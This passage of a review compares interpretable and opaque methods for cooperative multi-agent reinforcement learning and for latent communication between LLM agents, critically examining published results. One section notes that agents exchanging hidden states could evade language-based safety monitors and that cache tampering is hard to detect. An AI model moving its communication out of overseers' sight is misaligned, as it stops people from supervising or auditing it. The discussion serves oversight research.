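Longer training on the same data wouldn't help VDN, because it has nearly found the best possible sum, but training on different data could. If each agent chose A with probability $p$, the average for A would exceed the average for B by $32p - 12$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.375. An agent choosing randomly among three actions picks A with probability 0.333, so the sum would favour A if the agents had tried A slightly more often.

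QMIX also failed, although its mixer is more flexible and much harder to interpret. No monotonic mixer can match all the payoffs. If the first agent's score for A is at least as high as its score for B, the mixer's value for (A, B) must be at least as high as its value for (B, B), but the payoffs are −12 and 0. If the agent's score for A is lower, the mixer's value for (A, A) can't be higher than its value for (B, A), but the payoffs are 8 and −12.

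The monotonic constraint doesn't force the agents to avoid A, although Son and colleagues blame it for QMIX's failure. A monotonic mixer could assign 8 to (A, A) and −6 to the other eight combinations. Its total squared error would be 288, compared with about 320 for the values QMIX learned, and both agents would choose A. Training therefore reached a worse solution than the constraint allowed.

QMIX constrains its mixer so that agents can choose their actions separately, but this doesn't make the mixer readable. So when VDN does worse than a method with an unrestricted joint value, part of the difference comes from having agents choose separately, which may also lower the performance of methods with unreadable mixers.

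QTRAN, Son and colleagues' method, avoids the monotonic constraint. One network estimates the joint value without restriction. In this game, the agents' scores must add up to that estimate for the best joint action and to at least that estimate for every other joint action. QTRAN learned scores for A of 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to 8.00, and both agents chose A.

These scores are useful for choosing but not for explaining. If the first agent chooses A and the second chooses B, the scores add up to 6.13, but the true payoff is −12. Someone who used the sum to estimate what would have happened if the second agent had chosen B would be badly wrong.

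The same problem appeared in a larger task, in which predators got a reward of 1 for catching prey together and a penalty if one tried alone. With a penalty of 0.5, all three methods learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or more, agents trained with VDN and QMIX ran away from the prey. One version of QTRAN still learned to hunt at the highest penalty, 1.5, but the other never achieved a positive reward.

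*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that more recent methods often outperform QTRAN. It also points out that QTRAN's proofs show that the method satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every joint value function that agents could maximise through separate choices.

### Separate terms for pairs of agents

Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, tried to make the mixer both readable and more expressive than a sum. Their mixer adds a term for each agent and a term for each pair:

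$$Q_{tot} = f_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(Q_i) + \sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij} f_{ij}(Q_i, Q_j)$$

Each $f$ is a small neural network with one or two scores as inputs, and each $\alpha$ is a positive credit that depends on the state and the agents' histories. A person can plot $f_i$ as a curve and $f_{ij}$ as a coloured grid to see exactly how the mixer turns scores into a total. For the two guards, a pair term could show that the second guard adds nothing.

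A complete version would have a term for every possible group of agents. Counting the constant, that makes $2^n$ terms for $n$ agents, or 1,024 for a team of ten. Stopping at pairs reduces this to 56. On three difficult battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of tests based on StarCraft II, the team performed better as the researchers raised the maximum group size from one to two and then to three. They still recommend stopping at pairs because larger groups are harder to plot. The loss in performance here comes from a limit they chose for readability, though they were satisfied with how well the pairwise version performed. Across 12 StarCraft battles, it was among the best of the ten methods they compared.

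In one foraging task, agents on a grid have to work together to collect food that is too large for any one of them. At one step, two agents had individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03, and a credit of 0.10 as a pair. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two had learned to collect food together.

However, the division between individual and joint credit is not unique. The mixer can represent a true total of $Q_1 + Q_2$ as two individual terms or as one pair term, which gives different explanations for the same predictions. Liu and colleagues trained ten models from different random starting points on one StarCraft battle and found that the individual curves varied little. This suggests that the individual curves are stable, but it doesn't show whether the pair terms are.

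Pair terms don't solve the three-action game either. NA2Q keeps all its weights non-negative to satisfy IGM, which makes the mixer monotonic.

### Continued fractions

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, tried to include larger groups without a separate term for each. Their method, QCoFr, uses continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside one another. The mixer adds up several "ladders" of the form

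$$\hat{Q}_k = \cfrac{1}{w_1 \cdot Q + \cfrac{1}{w_2 \cdot Q + \cdots}}$$

Here $Q$ is the list of all the agents' scores, and each $w$ gives every score a weight. A ladder with $d$ levels covers interactions among up to $d$ agents. Each level has one weight per agent, so the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of agents. A ladder with four levels and ten agents has only 40 weights.

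Interpreting the result is harder than calculating it. Xu and colleagues rewrite the ladders as a sum of products of scores, such as $Q_3 Q_4$, and treat the coefficient of each product as the contribution of that group of agents. Ten agents form 385 groups of up to four members. Even for a team of five, the researchers displayed only the top five of the 30 groups. The rewriting also needs care, because a reciprocal such as $1/Q_1$ cannot be expanded in whole-number powers of $Q_1$ around zero.

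In a battle between five Marines and six, the two pairs with the highest contributions, 3.88 and 3.34, were concentrating their fire on the same enemy. A badly wounded Marine that withdrew had a contribution of 0.55, which Xu and colleagues interpret as not helping the team. But they also say it withdrew to avoid being killed, which may well have helped the team later. They had no independent measure of contribution to decide between these readings.

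The researchers compared QCoFr with nine other methods, including VDN, QMIX and NA2Q, and ran each one five times. On two foraging tasks, QCoFr did about as well as the best of the others. It did better than the others on almost all of six StarCraft battles, with the clearest advantage on the hardest ones. They also report that QCoFr had the best overall results on three battles from a newer version of the benchmark, which randomises the units and their starting positions.

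Readable credit therefore need not make a team worse than one trained with QMIX's opaque mixer. But the fractions account for only part of the improvement. QCoFr also has a module that extracts useful information from the agents' memories to set the credits, and it beat QMIX even with one-level ladders. When Xu and colleagues added this module to NA2Q, NA2Q improved but still trailed QCoFr on three of the hardest battles. They also tried a version in which each ladder used only one agent's score. This is more readable because the contributions add up, but it did much worse, especially when six Hydralisks fought eight Zealots.

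Xu and colleagues used two levels on the easier battles and six on the hardest. Performance improved as they added levels up to the best setting, then fell. They suggest that the deeper mixers fitted chance patterns.

They also say that weighted sums of continued fractions are universal approximators, meaning they can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This doesn't hold for the mixer they trained with the constraint on separate choices. To satisfy IGM, they make the output of every level positive, and the credits are positive too. $Q_{tot}$ is therefore always positive, so the mixer can't represent the −12 in the three-action game. No mixer that guarantees IGM can approximate every function of the scores anyway, since some functions fall when an agent's score rises.

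Positive outputs don't guarantee IGM either. In a ladder with one level, one agent and a weight of 1, raising the score from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, so the agent's highest-scoring action would get the mixer's lowest output. This may matter little in practice, since Xu and colleagues got similar or slightly better results when they relaxed the constraint in three StarCraft battles. But a team without IGM generally has to search for a good joint action while it is operating.

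The agents in both QCoFr and NA2Q are recurrent neural networks. A person can read how much credit the mixer gives to a Marine's attack, but not why the Marine attacked. The credits also depend on the full state, so an operator who wanted to see them during use would need information the agents don't have.

### Trees for both the agents and the mixer

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, replaced both parts with trees. Their agents use soft trees with a memory. Each test combines all of the agent's current inputs with numbers stored from the previous step. A second set of trees takes an agent's score and the full state and calculates a weight $W_i$ for that agent. The mixer then adds up the weighted scores:

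$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i W_i Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. In a battle with five agents on each side, two Zealots that were fighting had weights of 0.23 each, while a third that had fallen behind had 0.16. When one of the first two died, its weight dropped to the lowest on the team.

A weight measures how much the mixer counts an agent's score, which isn't quite the same as what the agent contributed. The difference also affects Liu and colleagues' proof that MIXRTs satisfies IGM, because the proof treats the weights as fixed, but the trees calculate them partly from the scores. Suppose one agent's score stays at 10 and the other's rises from 0 to 1. If this also raises the second agent's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the first's from 0.8 to 0.5, $Q_{tot}$ falls from 8 to 5.5, even though neither agent's score fell.

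On the landmark task with three agents, MIXRTs and most of the other methods covered about 95% of the landmarks. With four or five agents, MIXRTs covered 80% to 90%, and the others were less stable. On the easier StarCraft battles it performed about as well as QMIX, and on the harder ones it was close to the best method or slightly ahead. Liu and colleagues name no battle in which QMIX clearly beat it. They do give win rates for different combinations of agents and mixers on three hard battles, averaged over eight runs, with standard deviations:

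| Agents and mixer | 5 Marines against 6 | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 8 Marines against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with VDN's sum | 74.0% ± 8.4 | 82.0% ± 8.1 | 75.8% ± 14.0 |
| Networks with QTRAN's mixer | 55.5% ± 11.3 | 18.0% ± 14.3 | 71.1% ± 17.2 |
| Networks with mixing trees | 69.2% ± 15.4 | 87.9% ± 5.0 | 78.9% ± 10.4 |
| MIXRTs | 71.9% ± 12.7 | 84.0% ± 11.8 | 84.8% ± 9.2 |

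MIXRTs did worse than VDN on the first battle and worse than neural-network agents with the same mixer on the second. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the table shows no consistent loss from replacing the agents' networks with trees. Independent comparisons would strengthen the case, since two researchers, Zhu and Chen, worked on NA2Q, QCoFr and MIXRTs.

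It is doubtful that people can read these trees. Each agent uses 32 trees of depth three, which makes 224 tests, and every decision combines the results of all of them. The whole system has between about 21,000 and 63,000 parameters, roughly half as many as QMIX. Training became unstable with fewer trees, and performance fell with shallower ones. MIXRTs thus kept up with neural networks partly because of its size, which also makes it harder to follow than a single tree.

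Liu and colleagues summarise a decision by calculating how important each input was. To check these summaries, they removed some inputs by setting them to zero and measured the effect on the win rate. In a battle between three Marines on each side, removing the least important 10% of inputs reduced the win rate from 100% to 97%, while removing the most important 10% reduced it to 64%. The ranking therefore at least partly reflects how the agents choose. But when five Marines fought six, removing even the least important 5% lowered the win rate from 63% to 49%, so a short list of important inputs would leave out much of what the agents used.

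The researchers also ran a user study in which 20 people looked at scenes from StarCraft battles alongside the credits that MIXRTs, VDN or QMIX gave each agent. Participants rated how helpful the credits were from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. MIXRTs averaged 4.05, VDN 3.26 and QMIX 3.00, and these differences were statistically significant. Participants also took the least time with MIXRTs.

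The participants judged whether the credits fitted what they saw, but a plausible but wrong account could also fit. They didn't have to predict an agent's next action or find a fault. They also never saw the trees, because Liu and colleagues thought the number of inputs would frustrate non-experts.

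## Readable messages between language-model agents

LLM agents usually work together by sending each other text. One agent might write a plan, a second criticise it and a third carry it out, and a person can read all their messages afterwards. Some researchers have tried to make such teams faster and more accurate through latent communication, in which agents pass each other their models' internal numerical states, which people can't read. If teams perform better this way, then requiring readable messages lowers performance, just as requiring readable policies can.

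### How a language model processes a message

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A series of layers then processes these lists, and each layer produces a new list for every token, called a hidden state, which also reflects the tokens before it. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the end of the text to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

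Each layer also calculates a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to identify which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses those tokens' values. It stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

The sender's model goes through this loop 500 times to write a 500-token message. The receiver's model then reads the tokens and builds its own hidden states and cache from them. Reading is faster than writing because the model can process all the tokens at once. Latent communication skips some or all of this work.

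### How latent communication works

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods and classifies them by what the sender passes on, how the method matches it to the receiver's model, and how the receiver takes it in.

The simplest methods send embeddings. In CIPHER, the sender averages the embeddings of all tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one token. If "left" has a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, the average lies between their embeddings, so the message also conveys the sender's uncertainty. Other methods send hidden states, which reflect how the sender's model has processed the context. A third group sends the key-value cache, which holds the most information because it covers every token at every layer.

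These numbers are meaningful only within the model that produced them. The seventh number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the seventh number in another's. *Agent Primitives* (2026) avoids the problem by using the same model for every agent. It only has to renumber the cache positions so that the receiver's instructions come first and the sender's content follows.

A last-layer hidden state must be converted before it can serve as an input, even within the same model, because it differs from the embeddings that the first layer normally receives. LatentMAS, the method in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the hidden state by a matrix calculated from the model's own input and output embedding tables, so it needs no training.

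Sharing a cache between different models takes more work. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) first match the two models' tokens, since the models may split the same text differently. They then pair the models' layers, working back from the last, and train a small network, the fuser, to translate one model's cache for the other.

The receiver can take in hidden states as if they were the embeddings of a message. Interlat, the method introduced in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), places the sender's hidden states between two markers in the receiver's input, after a small trained adapter has rescaled them. LatentMAS instead puts the sender's keys and values in front of the receiver's own at every layer, so the receiver continues as though it had already processed the sender's input. In Cache-to-Cache, both models receive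 the same question, and the fuser adds the translated cache to the receiver's own. A trained switch for each layer determines whether the fuser adds anything at that layer.

In one of Zou and colleagues' teams, a question passes through four agents:

1. The planner's model reads the question and the planner's instructions.
2. It feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, up to 80 times, without ever choosing a token.
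3. The critic receives the planner's cache, reads its own instructions and does the same.
4. The refiner does the same with the critic's cache.
5. The solver receives the refiner's cache and writes the answer in text.

A person sees the question and the answer, but nothing in between.

### The bits-per-token argument

The usual case for latent communication is that text carries too little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens conveys at most $\log_2 V$ bits, which is 15 bits when $V$ is 32,768 and 17 bits when it is 131,072. Liu compares this with the raw capacity of a hidden state, which he puts at about 40,000 bits, and concludes that choosing a token compresses the state by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Du and colleagues repeat the figures of 15 and 40,000 bits from an earlier paper.

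The charted figure doesn't follow from Liu's assumptions. He describes a hidden state of at least 4,096 numbers with 32 bits each, or at least 131,072 bits. Even with 16 bits per number, the total would be at least 65,536. Either total would make the contrast larger, but the contrast is misleading for two reasons.

Agents send whole messages rather than single tokens. At 17 bits per token, a 500-token message can carry up to 8,500 bits, though ordinary prose carries far less because much of it is predictable. Liu accepts that longer messages carry more information and restricts his claim to messages of limited length, which may leave out the sender's doubts and the alternatives it considered.

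The other is that hidden states can carry less information than their capacity allows, because a model calculates them from the tokens it has read. If the planner has read 200 tokens, its hidden states can't distinguish more cases than those tokens can, which limits them to 3,400 bits however many numbers they contain. In LatentMAS, the later agents use the same model and work on the same question, so they could in principle recalculate the planner's whole cache from its prompt. The cache can save them work or let them benefit from additional computation, but it contains no new facts. A sender can contribute new facts if it has read a document that the receiver hasn't, or if it uses a different model that learned other things in training.

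Zou and colleagues prove a related claim that, under certain assumptions, text would need hundreds of times as many steps to express a series of hidden states without loss. Their estimates range from about 236 times for a model with 4 billion parameters to 471 times for one with 14 billion. But the receiver needs just the information that helps it with the task, and only experiments can show how much of that information is lost in text.

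### Interlat: sending a plan as hidden states

Du and colleagues tested Interlat on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 20 steps to complete a task. One agent wrote a plan, and a second agent, the actor, received the hidden states from which the first had generated the plan. The table gives the share of tasks the actor completed, first for kinds of task in the "seen" part of the benchmark and then for the "unseen" part.

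| Actor's model | Interlat | Interlat with the plan as text | Actor fine-tuned on written plans | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 61.2% / 57.5% | 54.5% / 47.3% | 57.9% / 50.8% | 50.5% / 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.5% / 65.4% | 64.3% / 62.4% | 67.1% / 64.9% | 62.1% / 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.7% / 70.9% | 62.9% / 60.8% | 69.4% / 70.8% | 63.6% / 58.4% |

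Interlat did best throughout, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. It beat the actors fine-tuned on written plans, the stronger text baseline, by 3.3 and 6.7 points with the smallest model and by 0.1 to 3.3 points with the two larger models.

When the 7-billion-parameter actor received hidden states from a different task, its success rate on seen tasks fell to 61.4%, slightly below its rate with no message, so the content of the messages mattered. However, part of the training rewarded the actor for responding differently to matched and mismatched messages, which may explain some of the drop.

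On MATH, a set of competition problems, Interlat solved 36.9% and the model fine-tuned on written reasoning solved 38.4%. Du and colleagues emphasise the hardest problems, where Interlat solved 15.8% and the fine-tuned model 15.1%. They suggest that writing forces a model to settle on one line of reasoning too early. The result on the hardest problems is weak support for this, because Interlat solved fewer of the second-hardest problems than the fine-tuned model did (27.5% versus 31.2%).

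Training a sender to compress its message from hundreds of hidden states to eight cut the time to generate a message from 9.19 seconds to 0.20. The actor's success rate on seen tasks was 66.4%, still above the 62.1% without a message. On unseen tasks it was 60.5%, below the rate without a message.

### LatentMAS: sending the whole cache

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with text-based teams on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They tested the chain of four agents and a team in which specialists in code, mathematics and science passed their work to a summariser. They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and ran two smaller sets of tests with Llama models.

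"Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems" reports that LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the text-based teams, produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens, and improved accuracy by an average of 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the specialists. The paper's detailed results for the Qwen3 models show smaller gains, averaging about 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists over 24 comparisons each. In several cases text did better. Some of the larger gains are also less impressive than they look, since on a set of 30 competition problems, for instance, 3.3 points is one more correct answer.

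These results are evidence against the idea that text discards nearly everything useful. If an agent's written message lost more than 99% of what its teammates needed, replacing it should raise accuracy by more than a point or two. Replacing text improves speed much more clearly than it improves accuracy.

Zou and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of thinking in hidden states from the effect of sending them. When agents thought in hidden states but communicated in text, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. But this version passed on only the last 128 tokens of each message. The ordinary text-based team, which used the same 8-billion-parameter model but sent full messages, scored 92.3%. The test therefore mostly shows the effect of cutting messages short.

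Token counts also leave out how much data an agent sends when it shares its cache. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value of each token in each layer, at two bytes per number. A cache for 1,000 tokens then takes up about 131 megabytes, while the same text takes up a few kilobytes. The difference hardly matters between agents on one machine, but it could matter a great deal over a network. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the amount of data by sending the cache of a single layer. Published figures don't always include the size of these messages. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), an audit of communication between agents, found that the exported logs for LatentMAS recorded a message size of zero, so the audit treated the true size as unknown.

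### Cache-to-Cache: combining two different models

Fu and colleagues tested pairs of models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In their main experiments, the receiver was always Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, paired with one of three other models. In the text version, the other model wrote an analysis of the question for the receiver to read. Cache-to-Cache was more accurate than text by an average of 5.4, 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points with the three models. On one set of questions, it took 0.45 seconds to answer, compared with 1.60 seconds for text.

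The comparison favours Cache-to-Cache, because Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 examples and gave the text-based pair no training. They ran two useful checks with Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the other model. One was to fine-tune the receiver by itself. The other was to train a fuser between two copies of the receiver, so that the second model knew nothing the first didn't. These are the averages over the four sets:

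| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Text from Qwen2.5 | 42.6% |
| Trained fuser with a second copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Trained fuser with Qwen2.5 | 48.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the different model makes a contribution of its own, and the last two rows support this, but the contribution is only about 1.5 points. A fuser that connected the receiver to a copy of itself already beat text from Qwen2.5 by 3.8 points. Most of the advantage over text could therefore come from the training and additional computation rather than from a richer message.

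*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) argues that a difference in accuracy alone can't show that information passed between the agents. It proposes comparing four conditions: no message, a message about a different question, a message the receiver generates for itself with the same amount of computation, and the real message. Du and colleagues tested the first two, and Fu and colleagues' experiment with two copies comes close to the third.

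### HyLaT: text, hidden states or both

*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by training all the agents on the same data. In its method, also called HyLaT, each message is a hybrid that begins with six hidden states, which replace the agent's explanation, and ends with a short conclusion in text, such as "My answer is B".

Training has two stages. In the first, a single model learns to answer questions both in this format and with a full written explanation. The training pushes the model's internal state just before the answer to be the same in both cases, which is meant to make the six hidden states carry what the explanation would have contributed. In the second stage, the agents learn to use each other's messages in conversations. Mou and colleagues found this stage essential, because without it 22% of the agents' responses were in the wrong format.

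The comparison included two other trained teams. One wrote its explanations and answers entirely in text. The other exchanged only hidden states until the final round, in which its agents also wrote their answers. Each team had three agents that answered a question, exchanged messages once and answered again. The researchers used 300 questions from each of eight data sets. The table gives the average accuracy of the individual agents, with the tokens and time per question:

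| Model | Messages | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Text | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| | Latent | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |
| | Hybrid | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | Text | 55.8% | 545 | 10.1 |
| | Latent | 54.5% | 46 | 0.8 |
| | Hybrid | 56.7% | 66 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Text | 68.1% | 749 | 12.8 |
| | Latent | 69.2% | 57 | 1.2 |
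| | Hybrid | 70.2% | 72 | 2.5 |

With the 1-billion-parameter model, readable messages took more tokens and time but did not reduce accuracy. The text-based team was the most accurate, though it used seven times as many tokens as the hybrid team and almost nine times as many as the latent team. The accuracy advantage over text that Interlat and Cache-to-Cache had reported disappeared when the text-based team received the same training as the others.

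The order changed with the 3-billion-parameter model, and text came last. This reversal came from the five data sets that also supplied training examples, on which the hybrid team averaged 82.9% and the text-based team 79.2%. On the three data sets the agents hadn't trained on, text was slightly ahead at 49.5%, against 49.0% for hybrid and 48.8% for latent messages. The larger model may have learned the familiar kinds of question better in the hybrid format. With so few questions, differences of a point or less could also be due to chance.

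Mou and colleagues included LatentMAS among the untrained methods. With the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged 38.1%, compared with 49.5% for agents that exchanged ordinary text without training. This is weak evidence about the original method, because Zou and colleagues designed LatentMAS for a single pass through a chain of agents. Mou and colleagues had to adapt it to repeated exchanges, and they warn that the change could have led them to underestimate its performance. With Qwen2, the adapted version scored below 5% on four data sets, which suggests that it wasn't working properly.

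A hybrid message is also less readable than a full text message. People can see which answer an agent gave and whether it changed that answer after receiving the others' messages, but not why. The short texts matter a great deal, since accuracy fell from 57.8% to 50.3% when the trained HyLaT agents exchanged only hidden states before the final round. It is unclear how much the hidden states contribute, because no team exchanged only short written answers. Such messages would use few tokens and be entirely readable, and if a team using them did as well as HyLaT, the hidden states would be unnecessary.

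All the models in the comparison are small, and Mou and colleagues say the benefits may not extend to larger ones. The LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters, still far smaller than leading commercial models. The case for latent messages could become stronger with model size if larger models have more information to share than fits in a short text message. It could also become weaker, since Fu and colleagues found smaller relative gains for larger receivers, which already had more of the information the other model could provide.

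### What people lose when they can't read the messages

Suppose a team of agents has to fix a software bug. The planner identifies the wrong file, the programmer changes it and the tester reports success. If the agents exchanged text, a developer could read the messages, find the first mistake and rewrite the planner's instructions. If they exchanged hidden states instead, the developer would see only a bad result, which any of the three agents or the conversion between their models could have caused.

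Text also provides a record for people who weren't watching, such as an auditor or an accident investigator. The messages show exactly what the planner told the programmer, which is often enough to find where the work went wrong. They don't necessarily explain why the planner chose that file, because written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced it.

Unreadable messages also make supervision harder. A program or a person can scan text for signs that agents are planning something harmful or passing on confidential data. Du and colleagues acknowledge that agents could in theory use latent communication to evade safety measures that rely on language. Tampering is also a risk, because nobody would notice a changed number by looking at a cache. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes watermarks for checking that a cache has arrived unaltered.

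Latent communication also restricts which agents can work together. Any language model can read a text message, including one written by another company's model. To exchange hidden states, agents need the same model or a trained converter, and Fu and colleagues note that the amount of training needed for converters grows with the number of models. Developers also need access to the models' internal states, which companies that sell access to their models without releasing them generally don't provide. Hybrid messages avoid part of this problem. Mou and colleagues teamed HyLaT agents with text-only agents, and they could communicate through the written part of the messages.

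Liu recommends latent communication when agents work closely together, no user needs to see the intermediate messages, the agents' models are compatible and speed is critical. He recommends text when people have to supervise the agents or when the agents belong to different organisations. These conditions can conflict. For example, users don't normally read the messages between a planner agent and a programmer agent, but a developer needs them when something fails.

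### Attempts to read latent messages

If people could reliably translate hidden states into text, agents could exchange fast messages that people could check when necessary. Zou and colleagues built a "debug mode" for this purpose. At each step, the agent produces its hidden states as usual and also writes a text for people to read, based on the same instructions and the same received cache. The next agent gets only the hidden states.

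Zou and colleagues checked 100 debug texts from grade-school mathematics problems by hand. When the agents' final answer was correct, 77 of 80 texts were correct. When the final answer was wrong, 18 of 20 texts contained an error. They conclude that debug mode is a reliable way to examine the hidden states.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the debug text is the same model's second attempt at the problem, not a translation of the hidden states. Both attempts are likely to fail on a hard problem and succeed on an easy one, so the two would often agree even if the text bore no relation to the hidden states. A better test would check whether details in the text match those the solver used. For example, if the text says that a shop sold 12 apples but the hidden states led the solver to calculate with 15, the text misreports the message, whether or not the final answer is right.

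Du et al. and Mou et al. instead plotted hidden states as points on a two-dimensional map. Messages about the same kind of task formed clusters, though nobody had labelled them by task, so the hidden states contain information about a message's subject. An operator could perhaps use such a map to notice a message on an unexpected subject, but not to learn its specific content.

Mou and colleagues also looked at which parts of the conversation an agent's model weighted most when producing its response. In the second round, it gave heavy weight to the other agents' hidden states when generating its own, and to their written answers when writing its final answer. They point out that these weights don't prove causation. They still describe the hidden states as opaque, and leave open whether messages could be made easier to decode without reducing performance.

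## Keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards

A designer who keeps the neural networks and explains their decisions afterwards loses no return, because the explanation doesn't change what the agents do. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) train a team with QMIX and then freeze its policy. Separate programs record the team's episodes, pick out particular moments and describe them for a human operator. Their best team succeeded in 86.7% of episodes on the landmark task. A badly written description can mislead the operator, but it can't lower the success rate unless the operator acts on it.

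### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin objects that such explanations can't be fully accurate, because one that matched the black box in every case could replace it. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it in some cases. She argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model, because nobody knows which 10% of the explanations are wrong. In a team of three agents, each with such an explanation, all three explanations would match their agents' models in only about 73% of steps if the mismatches were independent.

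Her conclusion about trust is too strong if the explanation predicts an action. A program can give the same observation to the network and to its simplified copy, compare the two actions, and withhold the explanation when they differ. The operator then gets no explanation for a tenth of the decisions, but every explanation they do get is for the action the agent chose.

This check can't detect an explanation that predicts the right action for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict the model's outputs fairly well even though the model never uses race. She thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the tool US courts use. The linear model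 depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin says it is entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through correlated facts.

Rudin would rather call many of these explanations "summaries of predictions", and accepts that such summaries can be useful. A partial explanation can also answer a particular question correctly. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a train agent took the longer braking distance into account when it chose its speed in the snow. A program can change only the braking distance and run the agent's network again. If the chosen speed stays the same, that change made no difference to this decision. The answer is exact because it comes from the network itself, but it doesn't cover other speeds or weather. Rudin's objection is strongest against explanations presented as descriptions of a whole policy.

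### Shapley values for agents

For a team, one such question is how much each agent contributed to the return. The Shapley value, the formula from game theory behind SHAP, answers this by imagining that the agents join the team one at a time. Suppose one agent earns 2 alone, another earns 4 alone, and together they earn 10. How much each agent adds depends on who joins first:

| Order of joining | First agent adds | Second agent adds |
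|---|---|---|
| First agent, then second | 2 | 8 |
| Second agent, then first | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The averages, 4 and 6, are the agents' Shapley values. The two agents earn 4 more together than the sum of what they earn alone, and the method splits this surplus equally. For $n$ agents, the value for agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

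Here $N$ is the whole team, $S$ is a group that doesn't include agent $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group earns. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$. The values always add up to the team's total, agents that contribute equally get equal values, and an agent that never adds anything gets zero. They depend only on how much each group earns, unlike the credit that value decomposition builds into training.

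A simpler method removes one agent at a time and measures how much reward the team loses. In the example of two guards, where the team gets 10 if at least one stays at the door, this method gives each guard zero, because the other guard is still there. The Shapley values are 5 each, which, unlike the zeros, add up to the reward. But two agents that each earned 5 separately would also get 5 each, so an operator who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell that the team needs only one guard.

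Calculating exact Shapley values requires the return of every possible group of agents. A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ groups, which is 1,024 for 10 agents and 1,048,576 for 20, and each group may need many episodes to give a reliable average. Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, criticise Shapley-based explanations for scaling poorly with the number of agents. The usual remedy is to randomly sample the orders in which agents could join the team. For 20 agents, 500 orders involve at most about 10,000 groups, roughly 1% of the total. This gives an estimate, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

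Defining a team "without" an agent is also hard. Deleting the agent may be impossible, because its teammates' networks take its position as an input. A researcher can instead make the agent stand still, move at random or follow an older policy, but these choices can give different answers. Suppose a landmark team scores 10, but only 7 when its third agent stands still and 4 when that agent moves at random and bumps into the others. The third agent's contribution is then either 3 or 6. Part of the measured loss may also come from the teammates responding badly to an agent that moves at random, because they never trained with one.

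### MACIE: what if this agent had acted differently?

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, combines Shapley values with a causal model. The method works in the following steps:

1. Fit a model to records of past episodes that predicts how each agent's actions affect the situation, the other agents and the outcome.
2. Replace one agent's actions with random ones and use the model to predict what would have happened.
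3. Subtract the average predicted outcome from the real one to get the agent's effect.
4. If the agents interact strongly, calculate Shapley values instead.
5. Turn the numbers into sentences, such as a statement of what share of the outcome an agent contributed.

In a small grid task with two agents, the team averaged 7.69. Replacing the first agent's actions with random ones lowered the average by 4.87, to 2.82, and replacing the second's lowered it by 5.33, to 2.36. In a predator-prey task, replacing one predator's actions with random ones raised the outcome from 0 to 8.33. A developer could use a result like this to decide which agent to retrain without having to read its policy.

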